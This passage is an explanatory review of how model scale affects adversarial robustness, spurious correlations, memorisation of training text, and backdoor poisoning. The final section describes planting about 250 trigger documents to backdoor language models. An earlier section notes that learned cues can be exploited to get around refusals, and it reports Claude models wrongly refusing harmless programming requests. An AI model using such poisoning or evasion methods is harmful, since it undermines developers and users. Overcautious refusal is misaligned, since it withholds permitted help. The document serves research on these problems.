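The constant *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations to reach. Their best network took a little over 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion and could be badly wrong. The formula also assumes the same kind of network and training throughout, so a better method could change the forecast.

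Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or the picture look like something else. Without these pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that larger networks could not reach 100% on this benchmark, however robust they were.

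### The best results as of 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses RobustBench data in which the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, again for changes of up to 8 per pixel. A modified version of WideResNet-94-16, the design behind the 73.71% result, achieved this score, so the improvement did not come from a larger design. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, possibly because it used an earlier version of the leaderboard. In either ranking, an attacker can fool the best network on about a quarter of the test pictures.

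Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison average 93.65% on these pictures, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.50%. On ImageNet, with attacks half as large, the figures are 77.94% and 91.00%. Some of this gap reflects differences in design. Across the 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average.

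Some researchers have turned from enlarging networks to giving models more computation when they answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mainly on small models that process both pictures and text. Extra computation that improved performance on ordinary inputs did not always help against attacks, but it could help considerably if training had prepared the model to use it defensively.

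## Whether larger networks lean more on spurious correlations

An attacker who exploits a spurious correlation needs to know the misleading cue but does not have to search for small changes that fool a particular network. Researchers often study such cues with Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images that combine photographs of birds with new backgrounds. Networks must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the images.

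| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of such images, but wrong on every waterbird in front of trees. Someone could make it misclassify a duck by photographing the duck in a forest.

Real networks use both the bird and the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same network on several versions of Waterbirds. When the background matched the bird half the time, accuracy in the worst group was 91.9%. It fell to 73.8% when the background matched 95% of the time, and to 38.4% when it always matched.

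Average accuracy can hide this weakness. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying all of them would add 1.2 percentage points to a network's average error on similar data. Researchers therefore report worst-group error, the error rate on the subgroup where the model does worst. If an attacker can choose the background, worst-group error is a rough estimate of the attack success rate, although it includes birds that the network would misclassify on any background.

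### When size made the worst group worse

The best-known evidence that larger networks rely more on spurious correlations comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the task was to recognise blond hair. Gender is a misleading cue in CelebA because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

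For CelebA, they trained versions of a small residual network with relative widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, a fixed, pretrained network converted each picture into a list of numbers, then a random layer turned the list into 1 to 10,000 features. Training adjusted only the weights on these features, so the number of features determined the model's size.

The main experiments used reweighting, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the data so that all four groups count equally. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group error on new pictures, in percent.

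| Dataset | Training | Best small model | Models large enough to fit all the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Reweighted | 25.6 | Over 60 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| CelebA | Ordinary | Over 50 | Over 50 |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | About 44 | About 44 |

With reweighting, larger models had lower average error but higher worst-group error. They classified every training picture from the rare groups correctly but did poorly on new pictures from those groups. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, while average error fell to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds.

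Networks of every size relied on the cue under ordinary training. Extra size mainly cancelled the benefit of reweighting, which worked on small networks but is available only to developers who already know the cue and have labelled the groups. Later accounts sometimes leave out the role of reweighting. For example, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a finding about ordinary training on unbalanced data.

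### How memorised exceptions keep the cue in use

Large networks can combine a cue with memorised exceptions in the following way.

1. The cue gives the right answer for most training examples, so relying on it quickly lowers the loss.
2. Most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land.
3. A small network cannot store each exception separately. To reduce the loss further, it has to rely more on the bird itself.
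4. A large network can recognise each exception by details unique to that picture and store the right answer. The loss then approaches zero while the network still relies on the background.
5. A new waterbird on land has different details, so the stored answers do not apply and the background decides.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a simulation, which they explain using the example of cows, usually on grass, and camels, usually on sand. The background matched the label in 90% of examples and was easier to learn than the animal. When the examples had no individual details, the model first relied on the background, then shifted to the animal and correctly classified new exceptions, such as a cow on sand. When every example had its own random details, the model memorised the exceptions it was trained on and failed on new ones.

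These exceptions have correct labels, so cleaning the data would not remove the problem. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traced the memorisation in large networks to a small portion of their neurons. These neurons substantially affected accuracy in the rare groups but had little effect elsewhere.

A large network could also fit all the data by relying mainly on the bird and memorising only the pictures where the bird is hard to recognise. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. In their linear model, each memorised example increases the norm of the weights, and training tends to keep that norm small, as it does in benign overfitting.

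Their simulated dataset shows when a model relies on the cue instead of the true feature. It has 3,000 examples, 90% of which follow the cue. The cue has almost no noise, while the true feature is noisy enough to indicate the wrong class about 16% of the time. A model that relies only on the cue must memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that relies only on the true feature must memorise about 476 examples. The table gives the same rough count for two other datasets.

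| Examples that follow the cue | Clarity of the cue | Memorised if using the cue | Memorised if using the true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost perfect | 300 | 476 |
| 50% | Almost perfect | 1,500 | 476 |
| 90% | Twice as noisy as the true feature | 1,040 | 476 |

The count leaves out models that combine both features, and models that must also memorise examples they would otherwise get right only by a small margin. But it agrees with the simulations, in which the effect of size depended on how many examples followed the cue and how clear the cue was compared with the true feature. When 90% of examples followed a clear cue, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When only half the examples followed the cue, or when the cue was noisier than the true feature, large models did better than small ones.

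Sagawa and colleagues also proved that a large enough linear model can get at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong, while one that cannot memorise gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof assumes a very clear cue and at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception, a much stronger imbalance than in Waterbirds.

### Why discarding data can beat reweighting

Reweighting changes how heavily training penalizes each mistake, but a model that fits every training example makes no mistakes to penalize. In the linear case, training for long enough leads to the same classifier whatever the weights on the examples. This is the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

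Subsampling instead discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, which changes how much a model has to memorise. In the simulated dataset, it would leave 600 examples, half of which contradict the cue. A model relying on the cue would have to memorise those 300, compared with about 95 for a model relying on the true feature.

On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting. The large network's average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small network's but higher than the 4.6% that the best network reached with ordinary training on all the images. With subsampling, larger networks did better than smaller ones on both measures.

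*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones. Suppose a classifier uses a single number that follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each class, and one class has 10,000 examples while the other has 100. The most extreme example typically lies about 3.85 from the class average in the larger class and about 2.51 in the smaller. The boundary runs halfway between these extremes, so it shifts by about 0.67 towards the smaller class. Discarding 9,900 examples from the larger class would remove the shift. If the numbers were instead spread evenly between fixed limits, both samples would reach almost to the limits, and discarding data would make little difference.

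Discarding data can also lower worst-group accuracy when developers know the classes but not the spurious cue. LaBonte and colleagues discarded landbirds from Waterbirds until the two classes were equal in size. This cut the landbirds on water, already a rare group, from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy fell. The same approach helped on CelebA because the only rare group, blond men, was in the smaller class, which lost no images.

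### Size under ordinary training

Developers often don't know which cues their data contain, so they usually train without group weights. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained several image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, this way at different depths and widths. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference. Among networks pretrained on other data, increasing depth from 18 to 152 layers reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%.

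Larger pretrained versions of BERT also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue is a negative word such as "never", which often appears in contradictions. Size had no clear effect on CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues had also found that larger size did no harm without reweighting. But larger networks still did poorly on some groups. In one comparison by Pham and colleagues, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for a published method that used group labels to focus on the group with the highest loss.

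LaBonte and colleagues found that the effect of size in pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters depended on whether and how the classes were balanced. With a suitable balancing method, increasing size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in models that fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points in models that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. The drop was largest on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are a misleading cue for toxicity.

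Even the largest BERT model did not fit all of MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy rose greatly with model size. Memorising exceptions requires enough capacity to store them, so this mechanism may matter less when a dataset is large and varied compared with the model. It could still matter when developers fine-tune a large model on a small dataset.

### Networks often learn the right feature too

A network that relies on a spurious cue may still have learned a better one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. The network that had never seen a mismatched background during training classified 94% of the worst group correctly, almost the same as the 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

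They therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the bird. On standard tests, this matched or beat methods that need much more computation. If large networks usually contain the right feature, reducing their reliance on a known cue may take little computation. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but left networks susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining also requires examples that break the correlation, which are hard to collect for a cue that nobody has noticed.

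### Regularisation can increase reliance on a cue

Weight decay can help when developers also use reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues made it 1,000 times stronger than their default on CelebA, which prevented large networks from fitting every training example and lowered their worst-group error. Average error rose, and a small network still had the lowest worst-group error.

Under ordinary training, the same kind of penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose a label equals the true feature exactly, and a cue has a correlation of 0.9 with that feature. With plenty of data and no penalty, linear regression gives the true feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights changes them to about 0.73 and 0.23. Some of the weight moves to the cue because one large weight adds more to the penalty than two smaller ones with the same total.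 Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 10 shrinks both weights below 0.1, so the model relies less on the cue but also predicts the label poorly.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, with enough data, the regularisation penalty that minimises error on ordinary test data lies in the range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious cue. A developer who tunes regularisation for average accuracy will therefore accept some reliance on the cue. Reweighting changes the effect because exceptions to the correlation then account for much more of the loss, and a model that cannot memorise them has to use the true feature.

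They also studied a highly overparameterised model with a random first layer, which behaves like linear regression with an extra penalty, even if the developer adds none. The model can therefore keep relying on a cue that unpenalised linear regression would ignore. The penalty's strength depends on the type of unit and the number of inputs per training example, but once the model is very large, adding parameters barely changes that strength. The theory therefore explains why overparameterised models could rely on spurious cues, but not why their reliance would keep growing with size.

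### Vision models trained on web data

In the largest comparison of sizes, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match pictures to written descriptions. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were not trained further for each task. The researchers used ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, in which models must tell city cars from country cars despite two misleading cues, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow.

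In the table, a correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column compares smaller and larger versions of the same model with the same training data and image settings.

| Measure | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change in larger versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.63 |
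| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.56 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.22 |

Larger models were clearly better at ordinary recognition but not at resisting two spurious cues at once. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.22 points, but this is weak evidence that size does harm because the results varied widely, with accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. Across three increasing sizes of one model, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then 50.4%, while for another model it went from 52.8% to 79.2% and then 58.4%.

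Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues agreed with the right answer, but at only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Larger models may therefore be better mainly at using context, which does not protect them from someone who deliberately chooses misleading context.

The choice of training data seems to matter more than network size. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, though the two sets of models also differed in design.

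Models that answer open questions about pictures also rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 such correlations from real images, and even the best were often misled. Further training on artificial examples made the models less likely to be misled by correlations they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

### Shortcuts in language models

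Language models can learn misleading cues from ordinary text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links these cues to confident false statements that persist as models grow. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that people can exploit this to get around refusals.

Models also learn spurious cues in post-training. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched for cases where chat models apply a learned behaviour in the wrong place. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

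The search produced 75 outputs for each model and type of failure. For wrongful refusals, all the outputs from Haiku and Sonnet were failures, compared with 1% from Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. For unnecessary computer code, the shares were 28% for Haiku, 15% for Sonnet and 32% for Opus, so greater ability did not consistently reduce failures. Because these outputs came from a search for failures, the rates in everyday use would be much lower. The developers have not published the sizes of these models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count. Murray and colleagues traced many such failures in an open model, Tülu 3, to patterns in its published post-training data. Many of these learned correlations survived the later stages of post-training.

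A cue can gain influence even if the post-training data do not contain it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt suggests a different one. Most of the base models tested already followed such cues in plain text. Training a base model on about 200 general examples of an assistant's replies, none with a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in a chat too.

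The clearest signs that larger language models are easier to steer come from cues in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), researchers put misleading patterns into the worked examples they gave models. Larger models were more likely to exploit these patterns, and even a pattern that appeared only once could have an effect.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for text with no apparent connection to the task that would push a model towards a chosen answer. Such text often worked better than a direct instruction, for instance at making a model always pick an even number. The effect was clearest in the Qwen family, where it appeared to grow with the models' capacity. Unlike putting a duck in front of a forest, this attack requires a search for text that works on a particular model.

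## How much training text larger language models memorise

A language model that has stored its training text can reproduce that text for anyone who prompts it. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have extracted training text, including contact details, from a production chat model using only prompts. Larger models may leak more of their training text if they store more of it.

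Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce passages of training text word for word. Researchers test for it by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues with the words that followed. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) uses 32-token prompts and counts a passage as memorised only if the next 32 tokens all match.

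Small details can change how much memorisation a test finds. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier team had listed as memorised by the same models, probably because small numerical differences in hardware and software changed a few tokens. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) found that recall dropped sharply when the prompt began slightly after the start of the training sequence.

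### Capacity in bits per parameter

A model that completes a sum correctly may have stored the answer or worked it out, so completing a passage does not prove that the model memorised it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training small models on random strings. Random strings, like random labels on images, have no pattern to learn, so any success in predicting them must come from memorisation.

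Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048, a token carries 11 bits of information and a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives the correct token a probability of *q*, specifying that token with the model's help takes −log₂ *q* bits. A model that has stored nothing gives it a probability of 1/2,048, so specifying it still takes 11 bits. A model that gives it a probability of 1/2 needs only 1 bit, so it has stored the other 10. The sum of these savings over all the strings is the total amount memorised. As the dataset grows, this total rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

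Memorisation in one model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 3.7 bits per parameter. That is roughly 3.1 megabytes, enough for 35,700 complete strings. Across different depths and widths, Morris and colleagues estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store training data.

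Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but these models had at most 20 million. If the same rate holds, a model with 8 billion parameters would have a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per training token, so it could store only a tiny share of its training data, though 3.6 gigabytes can still hold a great many complete passages.

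If developers follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter equals 3.6/20 = 0.18 bits per training token at every model size. A larger model can then hold more text in total, but not a larger share of its training text.

Experiments on real text also suggest that memorisation depends on the ratio of data to parameters. Morris and colleagues tested membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a passage was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. With one training example for every nine parameters, the attack scored 53.4% on a model with 124 million parameters and 54.6% on one with 1.56 billion, where 50% is random guessing. With one example for every 83 parameters, it scored 98.0% on the smaller model and 95.9% on the larger. The larger model was about as exposed as the smaller one when its training set grew in proportion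 to its size.

### How memorisation grows with size

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that larger pretrained models could reproduce a greater share of their training text. The share rose log-linearly with size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Chen and colleagues have since tested 20 models from six families with known training data, and describe the rise as near-log-linear. The table gives the number of memorised passages for three of the families. Counts are comparable only within a row, because each family had its own sample of text.

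| Family | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo1 | 5,800 | – | 11,300 | – | – |
| OLMo2 | 39,200 | – | 60,500 | 69,100 | 96,300 |
| OpenLLaMA | – | 22,900 | 26,700 | 31,400 | – |

An OLMo2 model with 32 times as many parameters as another memorised about 2.5 times as many passages. Memorisation rates differed much more between model families, by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, a family trained only on code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%, and OLMo1 had the lowest. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the training data. For example, OLMo3 had a lower rate than OLMo2 at the same size because its developers trained it on more text.

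Larger models also memorised more prose, which is more likely than code to contain private information. In the Pythia family, prose made up 5.5% of memorised passages at 1 billion parameters and 8.6% at 12 billion.

Model size and repetition combine to increase memorisation. Xu and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on the same 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from old books. They planted groups of 500 book extracts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. The table shows the longest continuation, in tokens, that each model reproduced perfectly from a 50-token prompt, with the number of extracts in brackets.

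| Parameters | Extract appeared 8 times | 16 times | 32 times | 128 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (248) |

None of the models reproduced 50 tokens of an extract that appeared fewer than eight times. The largest model needed less repetition than the others, and after 128 repetitions it reproduced 8,000 tokens of about half the extracts. Because all three models had the same training data, this is good evidence that size itself increases memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports that a 3-billion-parameter model memorised more than a 1-billion-parameter model trained under the same conditions.

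Size has a similar effect when developers fine-tune an existing model. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters one pass over a million short sequences. They left out any sequence that a model could already reproduce. A tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorisation rate by about 2.5 for chat logs, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web text, so memorisation grew more slowly than model size. These estimates rest on only five model sizes, and for code the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 5.2. The steep rise for web text also started from a very low level, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model memorising only 0.039% of the web sequences, compared with 3.72% of the code.

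### Llama models up to 405 billion parameters

The largest models in these experiments come from *Democratizing AI*, in which Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) continued training Llama models on long Wikipedia pages. They divided 800 pages into four groups of 200, trained the models on the first three groups one, four and six times respectively, and left out the fourth as a control. A page counted as memorised if the model could write its last 50 tokens exactly when given the text before them.

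Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of pages on average after six passes over the text. After the same training, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 memorised 47% and 67% respectively. Models of this size memorised about 5% of pages after a single pass, which Singh and colleagues call "catastrophic memorization".

The jump between 13 and 70 billion parameters may look more sudden than it is, because a model fails the whole test if it gets one token wrong. If a model got each token right independently with 90% probability, it would complete 50 tokens correctly only 0.5% of the time. At 99%, it would succeed 61% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy per token can raise the share of pages counted as memorised from almost none to more than half.

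These models had probably seen the pages before the single extra pass, because Llama 3.1's original training data included Wikipedia. The extra pass may therefore have strengthened existing traces of the pages. The experiment shows that large models can memorise a page after very little further training, but not that they can memorise a completely new page after seeing it once.

Before the experiment began, the 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce more than 10% of the control pages, far more than any other Llama 3.1 model in the experiment. During the continued training, however, it memorised new pages more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models did. Singh and colleagues think this is probably because they used the same training settings for every model, and very large models may need different ones. They also ran the 405-billion-parameter experiment only once. The slower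 result is therefore weak evidence that memorisation stops growing at this scale, particularly as the model had retained so much from its original training.

### Memorised text and predictable text

A model can also complete a training passage because the ending is easy to guess. If the passage reads "The murder was committed by John Doe", a model might supply the name simply because it is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, separate the two cases by comparing

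*P*(ending | its own opening) / *P*(ending),

where the denominator is the ending's average probability after 5,000 openings chosen at random from the training data. Suppose a model gives an ending a probability of 0.3 after its own opening. If the average after other openings is 0.1, the ratio is 3 and the ending is probably just common. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000 and the model has linked this ending to this particular opening. In their tests, the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski scored 3.0 in one passage, while the obscure "Autonomie Club" scored 3,358 in another.

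They applied this test to OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 to 13 billion. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual definition were predictable text. The share was highest for short endings such as names. Even in a set of sequences that each appeared only once in the training data, about 40% were predictable.

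As models grew, the number of truly memorised sequences rose, but their share of all the sequences the models could reproduce generally fell. Suppose a small model can reproduce 100 passages, 40 of them truly memorised, and a large model can reproduce 300, 90 of them truly memorised. The usual test, which counts reproduced passages, would show a threefold increase, while true memorisation would have risen by a factor of 2.25. Such counts can therefore exaggerate how much more large models memorise, although the larger models did memorise more.

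The size of this correction is uncertain. Tiwari and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each model, using endings they knew to be easy, and small models tend to give less distinct ratios. These differences could explain part of the fall in the share. Tiwari and colleagues also checked the ratio against a more direct measure, which compares models trained with and without a passage, and found a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages.

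### Faster learning or slower forgetting

Larger models may memorise more text because they learn it sooner. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), larger Pythia models memorised new training material faster than smaller ones but were slower to generalise it to related categories. If size mainly affects speed, comparing models after the same amount of training could make large models look worse than if training had stopped at the best point for each model.

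Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned models on sensitive records, including student essays with personal details and medical cases. Larger models memorised more when training continued past the point of lowest error on held-out data. When training stopped at that point, size had no consistent effect, although larger models memorised more of the medical cases regardless of when training stopped. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, but the least when it had a lower rate.

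Eichin and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did not memorise faster but forgot less, in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each update from other text can partly overwrite a stored passage, which helps explain why some passages need many repetitions to be retained. This effect was weaker in larger models. Weight decay usually added to the forgetting, but in the largest models it slightly favoured memorisation on average.

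The two findings about speed may differ because the studies chose passages differently. Eichin and colleagues studied passages that each model had memorised by the end of training, so the set differed from model to model. A small model retains mainly the easiest passages, which could make it seem to memorise as quickly as a large one. Their samples were also small, with 32 passages of each type. Under either explanation, a large model would still have memorised more text after a long training run.

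### Leakage is not control

Memorisation raises the risk that a larger model will leak private or copyrighted text, but it does not show that the model is easier to steer. Memorisation would make the model easier to steer only if it also made text planted in the training data more effective, which poisoning experiments test directly.

Memorisation rates also don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed. Researchers test passages they already have, while an attacker looking for a secret usually knows at most part of the passage. The most predictable text is also the least useful to an attacker, whereas leaking a rare phone number could do harm even if the model leaked nothing else.

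Most of these experiments used base models or models that the researchers had trained themselves. The clearest result for a released model without further training came from Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which could complete more than a tenth of the control pages. Those Wikipedia pages are public, but the model would also be able to complete any private text that appeared often enough in its training data. Safety training might make a chat model refuse to continue such text, and the rates for base models do not measure this.

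### Ways to reduce memorisation

Repetition has such a large effect that removing duplicates (deduplication) is the most obvious remedy. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with every duplicate removed, the models memorised many passages from small datasets. With enough data, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successes came from generalisation. Singh and colleagues suspect that models above a certain size could still memorise and leak text that appears only once, though their Wikipedia experiment could not test this cleanly. Chen and colleagues found that newer models memorised more passages in total despite deduplication.

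Developers can also remove the passages most likely to be memorised. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorise, using measurements from the model before fine-tuning. Removing the 10% of sequences with the highest predicted risk cut memorisation from 3.72% to 1.87% for code and from 0.86% to 0.01% for mathematical web pages. Removing a random 10% made little difference. Accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. A classifier trained on a small model could flag passages for a larger one, though less reliably as the size gap grew.

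Other methods change the training loss. Goldfish loss leaves out some tokens in each passage when calculating the error, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. If it later gets even one of them wrong, it no longer reproduces the passage exactly. In the Llama experiment, Goldfish loss reduced memorisation in the 70-billion-parameter models to about the level of the control pages. The 405-billion-parameter model still memorised slightly more as training went on, probably because it had learned some of the omitted tokens during its original training.

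Goldfish loss was much less effective in experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, where it hardly reduced memorisation of sensitive details. This may be because the two teams measured different things. Breaking up a 50-token copy is easier than hiding a short detail such as a phone number, and the tests by Ustaomeroglu's team could detect a stored detail even if the model did not reproduce it exactly. Dropout and weight decay also had little effect, so ordinary regularisation does not reliably prevent memorisation in language models, just as it does not in image classifiers.

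Stopping training early removed much of the memorisation but protected rare details least. The best stopping point depends on average error, which can keep falling while the model makes more passes over a few unusual records. In one experiment, 1% of the training records contained an unpredictable number. The model memorised those numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same records alone, because the easier majority prolonged training by several passes.

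Their method, TRAP, splits the data in half and first trains a reference model on one half. The main model then trains on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference model does. A pattern that appears in both halves raises the probability in both models and so avoids the penalty, but a patient's diagnosis that appears only in the main model's half is penalised. In models with up to 8 billion parameters, this brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise during training, achieved similar protection only by losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

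## Whether larger language models are easier to poison

A larger language model usually trains on more text, so a fixed amount of poison makes up a smaller share of its training data. If clean text dilutes poison, larger models should be harder to poison. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, according to *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the main test of this idea. For example, an attacker who needed 0.1% of the tokens would have to plant about 7,000 documents of typical length to poison a 600-million-parameter model and about 155,000 to poison a 13-billion-parameter model.

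### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues used more training data for larger models and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data at each of four model sizes. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows the small share of the training data that they made up.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share that was poison | Training tokens per poisoned token |
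|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to measure how far the trigger turned a model's text into gibberish. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of over 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough at any size.

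The number of documents needed therefore lies between 100 and 250 for all four sizes. It could still differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models, but it would have differed by a factor of about 22 if the attack needed a fixed percentage of the data.

Extra clean data might have weakened the attack while extra parameters strengthened it, so that the two effects cancelled out. To test the effect of data alone, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount. The attack worked about equally well across this fourfold range. Extra clean data therefore seems to weaken the attack very little, which leaves little for extra parameters to offset, so model size appears to make little difference in either direction for this simple behaviour.

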